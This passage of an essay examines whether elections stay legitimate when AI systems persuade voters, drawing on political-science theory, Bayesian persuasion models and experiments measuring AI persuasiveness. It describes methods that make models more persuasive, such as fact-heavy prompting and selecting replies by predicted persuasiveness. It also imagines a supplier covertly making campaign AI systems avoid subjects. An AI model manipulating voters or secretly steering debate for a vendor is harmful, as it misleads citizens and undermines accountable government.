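Lenz accepts that some people care deeply about a policy, but thinks they have usually chosen a side before the campaign begins. A panel survey that starts with the campaign will record them as loyal supporters who never switch. His results therefore show that campaigns seldom turn policy opinions into votes, but policy may still have helped form the loyalties people had when the campaign began.

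Parties rarely reverse themselves on a major issue, so researchers seldom get to observe how supporters react. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, were running a five-wave panel in Denmark when the Liberal Party did so twice, suddenly backing cuts to early retirement pensions and to the period for which people could draw unemployment benefit. Its voters quickly moved towards the new positions, even when they had previously held the opposite view. In *Party over Pocketbook*, the same researchers studied people with a personal stake in a policy. Party positions moved these people's opinions at least as much as earlier research would suggest, but did not lead them to go against their own interests. Schumpeter's exception for matters of money therefore seems to have held up fairly well.

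### Group loyalty, sharks and blame

The main modern statement of the view is *Democracy for Realists* (2016), by the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels. They explain voting mainly by group identity. In their account, people pick the party that seems to be for people like them, then adopt its policies and often its version of the facts. For example, the US federal deficit fell by more than half during President Bill Clinton's first term, but many Republicans told interviewers in 1996 that it had grown.

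Voters might still do the simpler job of rewarding governments when things go well and removing them when things go badly. Achen and Bartels doubted that voters do even this sensibly, and tested it on misfortunes that no government controls. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey coast. Holidaymakers stayed away, and resorts reported about three quarters of their rooms empty in high season. As Achen and Bartels recount in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), critics blamed President Woodrow Wilson, who was running for re-election that autumn, for failing to solve the problem. Achen and Bartels compared the state's four beach-resort counties with the rest, allowing for the 1912 vote and for counties with strong party machines, and found that Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the beach counties. They call this blind retrospection, because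 voters punished the government for their pain whether or not it was at fault.

Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, tested the finding in several ways, and Achen and Bartels answered each.

| Fowler and Hall's check | Their result | Achen and Bartels's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 fatal US shark attacks, 1872–2012 | The president's party lost 0.5 points in the county, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero | Few of these attacks did economic harm or led anyone to blame the president |
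| 396 ways of making the New Jersey county comparison | A smaller loss than the original in 91%, and not statistically significant in 74% | The alternatives ignore the state's politics and fit the votes less well |
| Towns in one Shore county, restoring an omitted town | The beach towns' extra loss fell from 12.8 points to 5.6 | Election procedures differed in 1916, so the revised data are wrong |
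| Coastal against inland counties in nearly 600 elections without attacks | A gap as large as New Jersey's in 32% | Coasts differ from inland areas for many familiar reasons |

Achen and Bartels are right that they never claimed sharks matter in general, and most of the alternative county comparisons still show Wilson down a couple of points on the Shore. But their last answer concedes too much. If coastal counties often swing that far from the rest of their state with no sharks involved, one state in one election cannot show that sharks caused the swing. The case is still disputed, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) is one of the latest papers on it. Fowler and Hall also mention the better-known finding that college football results sway elections, which later work judged most likely a false positive.

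Achen and Bartels's evidence for blind retrospection goes beyond shark attacks. They also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters punished the party in power for them most of the time, though by amounts that varied a good deal. Fowler and Hall did not test this finding. But voters who behave this way may not be irrational. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that events outside a government's control change what voters can learn about it. For example, a drought can reveal that a government let the reservoirs run down, and a sensible voter might vote it out for that.

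### What elections are for if they do not express a will

Schumpeter still saw a purpose for elections. He reversed the order of the classical doctrine, so that voters first choose who will decide and the winners then decide the issues. He defined democracy as an arrangement in which people win the power to make decisions by competing for votes. The voters' role is to produce a government and to remove it when they have had enough of it. His theory allows for a manufactured will, because competing for votes includes working up support. He did not require the competition to be fair, and compared it to business, where competition is hardly ever perfect and sometimes fraudulent. He thought democracy shades gradually into autocracy as competition weakens.

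Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who describes democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, defends an even more minimal view of democracy in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). He argues that elections let people change governments without killing each other, because losers accept defeat when they may win next time. Even choosing governments by coin toss could keep the peace this way, he argues. Voting works better than a coin toss because it also shows each side roughly how many people it would face in a fight.

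A rough calculation shows when a losing party should accept defeat. Suppose the party values a term in office at 100. If it accepts the result and has a chance *p* of winning the next election, acceptance is worth 100*p*. If it rebels, it has a 40% chance of seizing office but loses 20 whether or not it succeeds, so rebellion is worth 40 − 20 = 20. The party should therefore accept defeat as long as *p* is above 20%. With an even chance next time, acceptance is worth 50, well above the 20 from rebelling. This reasoning holds even if voters are neither wise nor independent, as long as the losers have a real chance of winning later.

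The political theorist Lisa Disch accepts much of the evidence about how preferences form but does not find it disappointing. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she argues that people were wrong to expect preferences to exist before anyone tried to represent them. Suppose nobody in Alder's country had thought of "rural patients" as a group until Alder's campaign started speaking for them, and people in distant villages then noticed what they had in common and began making demands together. The campaign would have helped create the constituency it claimed to represent, and Disch thinks representation normally and properly works this way.

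Disch therefore needs another way to tell good representation from bad. She judges the political system as a whole by whether citizens and rival politicians can challenge the claims that representatives make in citizens' name, a quality she calls reflexivity. Alder's speeches about rural patients could pass that test, since Birch or the patients can answer them. A million private conversations would be less likely to pass, because rivals cannot hear them.

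### Does AI then change nothing?

Realists argue that leaders and the media have always manufactured the popular will, and that elections conferred authority anyway, so a better tool for manufacturing it, such as AI, changes nothing in principle. Lippmann would have disagreed, because he thought that psychological research and modern communications had transformed this old practice, and that the change would matter more than any shift in economic power.

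The argument also goes beyond the evidence. Lenz's voters and the Danish Liberals changed their opinions to fit a party they had already chosen, but they kept voting the same way. Lenz concluded that campaigns are unlikely to persuade many people with policy appeals. Alder's systems, by contrast, changed people's votes. Realists can fairly say that parties have long manufactured their followers' policy views, but the same research suggests that party loyalty makes votes hard to change. A technology that changed them easily would do what most campaigns had failed to do.

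Even if every vote were manufactured by other people, the number of people manufacturing them would matter. Suppose 101 local opinion leaders each have 99 followers who vote exactly as they are told, and each leader independently has a 55% chance of backing the better candidate. The better candidate wins about 84% of the time, because the leaders' mistakes partly cancel out. With 1,001 leaders the figure is above 99%, and with one leader controlling all the votes it is 55%, although the electorate is equally manufactured in all three cases. The single leader also decides who governs.

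Realists can fairly reply that the making of opinion was never so widely shared. Lippmann noted that the real leader is often a newspaper owner, and local notables tend to read the same papers. A dominant AI persuader would then differ from a press baron only in degree. But the realists' own justifications for elections depend on degree. If Alder's party gained a lasting lead in persuasion that cut its rival's chance at the next election to 5%, then in the earlier calculation accepting defeat would be worth 5 to the losers and rebelling 20. The losers would no longer have that reason to keep the peace, even though the votes would be no more manufactured than before. Schumpeter might still call such a system democratic if rivals remained free to run, though it would have moved some way towards autocracy on his scale.

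Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, political scientists who share the realists' doubts about independent voters, have recently argued that it also matters how the popular will is made. They think people work out what they want as members of lasting groups, where they learn to bargain with others whose interests differ. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and rural organisers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some of its rural members supported the ruling. ISAIAH stayed together, and its former director credits years of regular meetings in which the groups had practised settling their differences. The following year it belonged to the alliance behind a large package of state social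 legislation.

A campaign could use AI to send each of those groups a tailored message, and might win the same votes more cheaply. But the supporters would not know each other or what the campaign had promised the other groups. Farrell and Han expect such alliances to be brittle, though they propose this as a research question and have not yet measured it. They also think AI might help groups find common ground. They do not assume that groups are always good for democracy, since civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis gain power.

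The other difficulty for the realist argument is that even to evict bad governments, voters have to notice that things have gone wrong, hold the government responsible and be willing to try someone else. They can do this with little thought and still give governments a reason to work. Suppose a lazy government has a bad year before half of its elections and a diligent one before a fifth, and voters blindly throw out any government after a bad year. Diligence then raises the chance of re-election from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the government has an AI system that persuades voters not to blame it for nine in ten of those bad years. A lazy government then wins 95% of the time and a diligent one 98%, so the reward for diligence falls from 30 percentage points to 3.

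Achen and Bartels's own work suggests that blind retrospection already depends on persuaders. They stress that people's suffering is unlikely to count at the polls unless politicians or groups present it as a political problem, and they describe two historical cases in which nobody explicitly blamed the government and voters did not punish it. If the opposition can reach voters, somebody will tell them whom to blame for their losses, but if one side can out-talk everyone else, it may be able to keep the subject from coming up or shift the blame to its opponents.

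Governments have always tried to shape how voters see conditions, and the Republicans who wrongly thought the deficit had grown show that party loyalty can distort that view without AI. But a voter who asked an honest AI system what the government had done about the reservoirs might assign blame more accurately than any electorate in Achen and Bartels's data. The realists are right that AI would not be corrupting a pure popular will. However, they defend elections as a way to keep rivals competing and remove failed governments, and a sufficiently one-sided AI persuader could stop elections from doing either.

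## The view that competition between persuaders keeps elections legitimate

Those dangers depend on one side having a persuader that the other can't match. But Birch's campaign could rent AI systems as good as Alder's. Voters would then hear from both sides' systems, and each system could point out what the other had exaggerated or left out. On this view, the election would still be legitimate, just as a trial can be fair when both sides have brilliant barristers.

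The argument claims that equal efforts offset each other, so the election comes out as it would have without AI. It also claims that voters end up better informed, because they hear the best case for each candidate. Either claim could be true without the other. If voters learn a lot from the campaign, some of them should change their votes, and those changes may not cancel out. And if two campaigns frighten voters equally well, the result may stay the same although nobody has learned anything.

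### Mill and the pluralists

The best-known defence of open argument is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, that it often holds part of a truth the accepted view lacks, and that having to answer even a false opinion keeps people from repeating a true one without understanding it. In politics, he expected people to combine the partial truths of rival parties only through "the rough process of a struggle between combatants fighting under hostile banners".

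Mill's defense of open debate had conditions that AI campaigns might not meet. He wanted people to hear arguments from those who sincerely believe them, whereas an AI system would argue the other side just as readily for another client. He also thought that the clash of opinions does little for committed partisans and mainly benefits calmer bystanders. If Lenz is right that many voters adopt the positions of the side they already prefer, there may be few such bystanders.

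Pluralists apply a similar idea to power. James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic would contain so many factions that no single one could easily form a majority and oppress the rest. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, and found that different people had the most influence over urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Pluralism requires only that no group dominates everything for long, not that voters are wise or that the best argument wins, so it is easier to reconcile with the realists' evidence than Mill's view is.

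### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have worked out when competition makes persuaders reveal more, starting with a model of a single persuader. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagined a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for example by choosing forensic tests, but must report the full result truthfully.

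Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with a less thorough investigation, which incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty defendants get an incriminating result.
- Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 also get an incriminating result, and the other 40 get a result that clears them.
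- The judge therefore sees 60 incriminating results. She knows that half of them belong to innocent people, which is just enough for her to convict all 60.

The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she reasons perfectly, but she convicts twice as many people as are guilty. The investigation also doesn't make her more accurate. She is right about 70 of the 100 defendants (the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits), and she would have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone.

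This would not be manipulation under Christiano's definition, because the prosecutor exploits no flaw in her reasoning. An AI system could do the same for Alder without lying, by choosing which questions to investigate.

### Adding a defence attorney

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, gave the prosecutor an opposing attorney who wants acquittals and can also order tests. Each attorney can add to what the judge knows but can't take anything away. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that the judge learns the whole truth in the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which neither attorney gains by changing strategy.

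The attorneys choose their tests simultaneously in the model, but the result is easier to understand if they take turns. The sequence starts with 60 incriminating results, 30 of which are correct. The defence orders a test that identifies one guilty person for certain. The judge convicts that person but acquits the other 59, because fewer than half of them (29) are guilty. The prosecutor then orders a test that clears one innocent person, and the judge convicts the remaining 58, because half of them are guilty. One attorney or the other always has a reason to order another test until the judge knows who is guilty, and she then convicts exactly those 30 people.

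This supports the claim that competition informs people more than the claim that the persuaders' efforts cancel out. The prosecutor alone would have got 60 convictions and the defence alone none, but when both make their case, the number of convictions is the one the facts justify. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) extends the analysis to several listeners and finds that full disclosure is always one possible equilibrium when the persuaders' interests are opposed.

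Competition does not always bring out the truth, however. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug companies, each selling a drug that works well for 20% of patients. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either keep quiet or let every patient find out whether its own drug would work well for them. The table gives the share of patients who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

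| | Company 2 keeps quiet | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 keeps quiet | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 discloses | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does. Patients therefore learn nothing, although both companies would sell more if they agreed to disclose. If each company could also test its rival's drug, it would want to, and patients could learn everything.

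The general condition is that each persuader can, acting alone, raise the total information to any higher level that all the persuaders could reach together. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that rivals never reveal less than they would by colluding when this condition holds, but sometimes do when it fails. This makes opposition research useful in an election. Birch would not volunteer the plan to close rural hospitals, so voters depend on Alder's campaign to find it. AI systems that can read every budget and voting record should make such plans easier to find. They would help less with secrets that only one side knows, such as what Alder has privately promised a donor.

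In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye tested the theory in a laboratory and found that two competing senders together revealed more information than a single sender did.

### What the proofs assume about listeners

Gentzkow and Kamenica's listener takes in all the evidence without spending time or effort and draws the correct conclusion from it. Christiano's voters have jobs and families, so they stop gathering information long before they have heard all the evidence. A voter who gives the campaign ten minutes will hear what each system presents first and may miss the evidence that would have settled the matter.

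The proofs also assume that nobody can drown out a rival by sending large numbers of useless messages. Campaigns have always been able to do this to some extent, and AI makes it very cheap. If Alder's systems can't rebut the evidence about a bill, they can distract voters with messages about forty other topics.

The evidence in the basic model is public as well. In the version with two attorneys, each sees a test result privately and may withhold it, but the judge knows which tests they ordered and can be suspicious if they don't report a result. Voters rarely know what a campaign has investigated. Birch also cannot respond to a private conversation by ordering the equivalent of another test. Opening the conversations to rivals would bring an election closer to the model.

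### Experiments in which people hear both sides

Political scientists have studied competing messages through framing experiments, in which people read a statement that stresses one consideration about an issue. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that most earlier studies had shown each person only one side. One of their questions was whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some people heard about the value of free speech, others about the risk of violence, and others about both. A single frame moved opinion in its direction, but people who heard both tended to choose the side that fitted values they already held.

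In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman also varied the strength of the frames, based on ratings collected beforehand. Opposing frames of equal strength roughly cancelled out. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong one, even if the weak one was repeated. A frame counted as strong if people found it persuasive, whether or not it was sound, so a misleading frame could beat an accurate one.

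In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when competing messages arrived at different times, people usually gave more weight to the latest, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Two equally persuasive AI systems might therefore fail to offset each other if one reached voters a month before the election and the other the night before.

The large experiments on AI and political opinion mostly measure what a persuader can do when no opponent answers it. Hackenburg and colleagues matched each participant with one persuader. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes election experiments in which each voter talked to a chatbot that promoted one candidate. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that even accurate claims can mislead by omission, a problem that an opponent might fix.

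Two other experiments did have AI systems argue opposite sides to the same person, though they tested factual claims instead of votes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims were true, then either questioned two AI debaters that took opposite sides or talked to a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject.

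| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 claims, two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Covid-19 claims, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the Covid-19 study, the average for the single adviser doesn't show how often people changed their answers. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, it talked them out of it about half the time. Adding an opponent made this less common among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 22.9% of their sessions with one adviser and 8.6% of their debates. For sceptics, debate's advantage over the single adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

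In both studies, competition made people more accurate, rather than merely cancelling out the persuaders' effects. Accuracy after debate was still modest, and three in ten judgments about Covid-19 remained wrong. But the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% crosses the 50% mark on which Condorcet's theorem depends, so it could matter a great deal in a large electorate. The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, however, and voters who follow the same debate will tend to make the same ones.

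It is also unclear how much people learned about the subject. Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a related point that the debaters had not discussed. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. AI judges benefited less reliably than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may have been due to chance. A voter who asks an AI assistant to weigh up the two campaigns might therefore lose some of the benefit of hearing both.

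The experiments provide reasonable support for the claim that opposed AI systems can help people judge facts. They provide less evidence about elections, where voters must also decide which facts matter. Voters may also prefer not to listen to the other side, whereas participants in these studies had agreed to hear both debaters.

### Two nearly equal persuaders in a close race

Rival campaigns are unlikely to have systems of exactly the same quality. Suppose 150,000 supporters each of Birch and Alder are open to persuasion, and all of them talk to both campaigns' systems. Alder's system is slightly better, and 12% of Birch's persuadable supporters switch to Alder, while 10% of Alder's switch to Birch. Without AI, Birch would have won by 510,000 votes to 490,000. The table compares this case with two others.

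| | Voters Alder gains | Voters Birch gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's system is slightly better | 18,000 (12% of 150,000) | 15,000 (10% of 150,000) | Birch wins, 507,000 to 493,000 |
| Both systems are four times as effective | 72,000 (48% of 150,000) | 60,000 (40% of 150,000) | Alder wins, 502,000 to 498,000 |
| The systems are equal, but Alder has fewer persuadable supporters | 18,000 (12% of 150,000) | 6,000 (12% of 50,000) | Alder wins, 502,000 to 498,000 |

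In the first case, 33,000 people change their votes, but most of the changes cancel out and Birch still wins, as defenders of the offsetting argument expect. This result depends on Birch's fairly comfortable initial lead. If Birch had started only 4,000 votes ahead, Alder's slight edge would have decided the election.

In the second case, Alder's system is better than Birch's by the same proportion as before, yet Alder wins. The stronger both systems are, the more closely they have to match for Birch to keep the lead. If Alder's system wins over 12% of Birch's persuadable supporters, Birch keeps the lead with a system less than half as effective, but if it wins over 48%, Birch needs one at least 86% as effective. An arms race in persuasion could therefore make elections more sensitive to small differences between the campaigns' systems, even if neither side has a much better one.

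The third case is awkward for the offsetting argument because the two systems are equally persuasive, yet the result is different from what it would have been without AI. Alder wins because Birch's supporters were less committed. Someone who thinks competition informs voters could still accept this result, since everyone heard both sides and more of Birch's supporters than Alder's found a reason to leave.

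### Rulers who take turns

Alder and Birch persuade voters at the same time. Rival parties also take turns in government, and each new government inherits the opinions the last one left. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what elites who take turns in power would do if persuasion became cheap.

In each period of the model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies, such as open or closed borders. Its preference depends on circumstances, which may change by the next period. The elite needs the support of at least half the public to carry out a policy, but it can pay to change public opinion first. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.

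Kunievsky proved that an elite with no rival never moves opinion away from an even split, and often spends resources to move it closer to one. The elite benefits from a divided public because it can then easily assemble a majority for whichever policy it wants next.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how strange this is. Suppose the elite values getting its way at 1 in each of two periods, but discounts the second by 10%. Changing the minds of a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*², so moving opinion by 10 percentage points costs 0.25 and moving it by 20 points costs 1. The elite currently wants open borders, and 65% of the public agrees. In the second period, it is equally likely to want open or closed borders. Although the elite already has a majority, it does best to shrink that majority to about 60%, because it would then have fewer minds to change if it came to want closed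 borders.

Now suppose that a rival elite, which always wants the opposite policy, will rule in the second period. The rival could easily reverse a narrow majority, but it values getting its way at only 1, so it won't move opinion by 20 points or more. The first elite therefore raises support for open borders from 65% to 70%, and the rival leaves it there. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". The protection is partial because if circumstances change and the first elite comes to want closed borders, the 70% majority will favor its rival instead.

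With these numbers, competition leaves the public more united than a single elite would. But the lock holds only if persuasion is expensive. If the cost falls to 2*x*², the rival can reduce even unanimous support to an even split for 0.5, which is less than the policy is worth to it, so no majority is safe. Kunievsky solved the long-run, two-elite version numerically and found that low costs again drew opinion towards an even split. If AI makes persuasion cheap for both sides, competition may therefore protect public opinion less than it used to.

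The model leaves out much of what defenders of competition rely on. The two elites never persuade at the same time, so nobody hears one answer the other. They alternate in power on a fixed schedule, so no election decides who rules. Citizens have no reasons for their opinions and never become suspicious, so only the expense of changing their opinions protects them. Kunievsky also defines polarisation as an even split, and so counts a country as fully polarised even if its two halves disagree only mildly.

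Kunievsky's model still gives a reason to doubt that alternation in power is enough to make elections legitimate. Once persuasion is cheap, majorities in its two-elite country hardly constrain the rulers, because each ruler can create a new majority. Someone who, like Przeworski, values elections only because they let power change hands peacefully would find little wrong with that country.

### What an equal contest leaves out

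Suppose that competition does preserve the result. Each campaign uses methods that everyone would call manipulative to frighten 15,000 of the other's supporters into switching, and Birch still wins by the original 510,000 votes to 490,000. Birch would also lead without the manipulated ballots, so the offsetting argument is a good reply to anyone who disputes the result. But it doesn't justify what was done to the 30,000 people who voted for reasons unrelated to either candidate's plans.

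Competition would fix this if honest reasons always beat manipulative ones. Mill did not think truth had a built-in advantage, and Chong and Druckman's results show only that persuasive frames beat unpersuasive ones. If fear works better than argument, campaigns that want to win will use fear, and a campaign that refuses will lose votes to one that uses it.

Equally matched persuaders may also leave important subjects alone. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people exercise power by keeping issues out of public debate as well as by winning the debate. If both parties have neglected the reservoirs, neither campaign's system has much reason to mention them. Gentzkow and Kamenica also note that when persuaders act in sequence, each may withhold information it would like people to have, because releasing it would provoke further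 revelations. Alder's campaign might keep quiet about Birch's donors so that Birch's campaign doesn't start looking into Alder's.

Some interests have no persuader at all. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider complained in 1960 that pluralism's "heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". Pluralists such as David Truman had answered similar worries by arguing that neglected groups would organise once they were threatened. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often don't. Each member benefits from the group's success whether or not they contributed, so most leave the work to others. Ten million shoppers who each lose a few dollars to a tariff may have a weaker lobby than a dozen firms that each gain millions.

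AI could make competition between persuaders fairer by making good advocacy cheap. A tenants' association could afford a system that argues as well as the landlords' system. It would still need money or volunteers to get voters to listen, and children and people not yet born can't hire a system to argue for them.

Competition reveals the least when the persuaders want to hide the same thing. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, some persuader wants people to know it. Gentzkow and Kamenica changed their own trial example so that this condition fails. The defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. The attorneys still disagree about the verdict, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn how the CIA interrogates people. They would reveal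 nothing if they colluded, and they reveal more when they compete, but not necessarily everything. If they care about secrecy to a certain degree, the judge might convict when she is only 75% sure that the confession was legal, and acquit when she still thinks there is a 25% chance that it was.

Rival candidates can share an interest in avoiding a subject too. Both may depend on the same loophole in the campaign finance laws, or have voted for the same failed war. A company that supplied both campaigns with their AI systems could make those systems avoid other subjects for its own benefit, without either candidate knowing.

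## How strongly AI persuades: the experiments

Alder's 15,000 extra votes are hypothetical, but researchers have measured how far real AI systems can move political opinions. AI systems beat expert human persuaders in text conversations to which people gave their full attention. But most of the effect disappeared within months, and a chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday use changed opinions very little.

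### How the experiments work

In most of the experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system that argues for the statement, and then rate it again. A control group also rates the statement twice but chats about something other than politics. Researchers need this group because people often answer differently the second time even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 54 among people who heard the argument and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The *persuasive effect*, the average change that the conversation caused, is then 14 minus 2, or 12 points.

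An effect of 12 points is a change in people's average rating, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If 100 people all move from 30 to 42, the average rises by 12 points, but nobody has come to support the statement. The average rises by the same amount if 24 of them change sides, moving from 25 to 75, and the rest stay put. Some researchers instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy, also in percentage points, so results from different experiments can look comparable when they are not.

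Neither measure shows how people vote. Lenz found that voters rarely switch to the politician who agrees with them on an issue, so someone whom AI persuades to support rent caps may well keep voting for a party that opposes them. Participants also usually give their final answer within minutes of the conversation, while voters may have months to forget it before an election.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

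The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or one of several AI models, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

The researchers sought out good human persuaders and gave them reasons to try hard. They ran a three-week tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and they recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. The top performers in each skilled group won up to £1,000.

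| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected lay people | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

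AI moved opinion by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, to check whether the group averages hid anyone as persuasive as AI. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

AI was also the most persuasive on all ten proposals. Its lead was wider among participants who were initially less favourable to the proposal and among those who knew less about the subject. AI won over 48% of the people who began opposed, while the different groups of human persuaders won over between 24% and 34%.

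The researchers gave 43 of the debaters a chance to learn from the AI, because board-game players have improved by studying the programs that beat them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind. They could also see what the AI would have said at any moment in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

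Slowing the AI down did close the gap. The debaters had been sending about 54 words at a time and taking a minute and a half to write them, whereas the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their messages to about 51 words on average. The models obeyed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. If *E* is the average they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next target is

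(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

A model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would get a target of 42 words, to bring its overall average down to 51. With these limits, AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, give or take 1.7 points.

### Facts by the dozen

AI's lead therefore seems to depend on how much it can write, which fits earlier work by some of the same researchers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. They prompted the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or recasting the issue in terms of the participant's moral values. The most effective prompt, to supply facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt only to be as persuasive as possible.

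The same researchers made models more persuasive through post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to produce text. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how each reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9. That matched a leading commercial model from the previous year, so a campaign would not need the most advanced AI to persuade people effectively.

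Personal data made the models more persuasive, but by much less than many people had feared. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models information about each participant, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, persuasion rose by less than half a point. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points.

In both projects, the researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. In the 2026 experiments, AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims could account for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. (They used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.) After they adjusted for the number of claims,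 the remaining gap between AI and humans was small enough to be chance.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims and did no better. Slowing the AI changed the number of claims and the length and speed of its messages, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

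It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a given person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This last explanation would worry anyone who thinks a vote must express the voter's own judgment, because people would be responding to the length of the list rather than the reasons on it.

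Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same fact-heavy prompt in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that it made no difference overall. In their second experiment, it raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. These figures are based on the share of people who supported a policy, so they are not comparable with the ones above. Conversations with more numbers and named sources were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the AI urged people to do something, such as call their representative, were much more persuasive, though the AI may have made such suggestions mainly to people it had already persuaded. Using many facts may be one good method among several, and some models seem to do better with another.

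Prompting a model to use many facts also makes it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 78% of the claims made by a version of GPT-4o were accurate with other prompts, but only 62% were with the fact-heavy one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average for all the conversations. But the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people, since a model told to make things up became less accurate and no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model told to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

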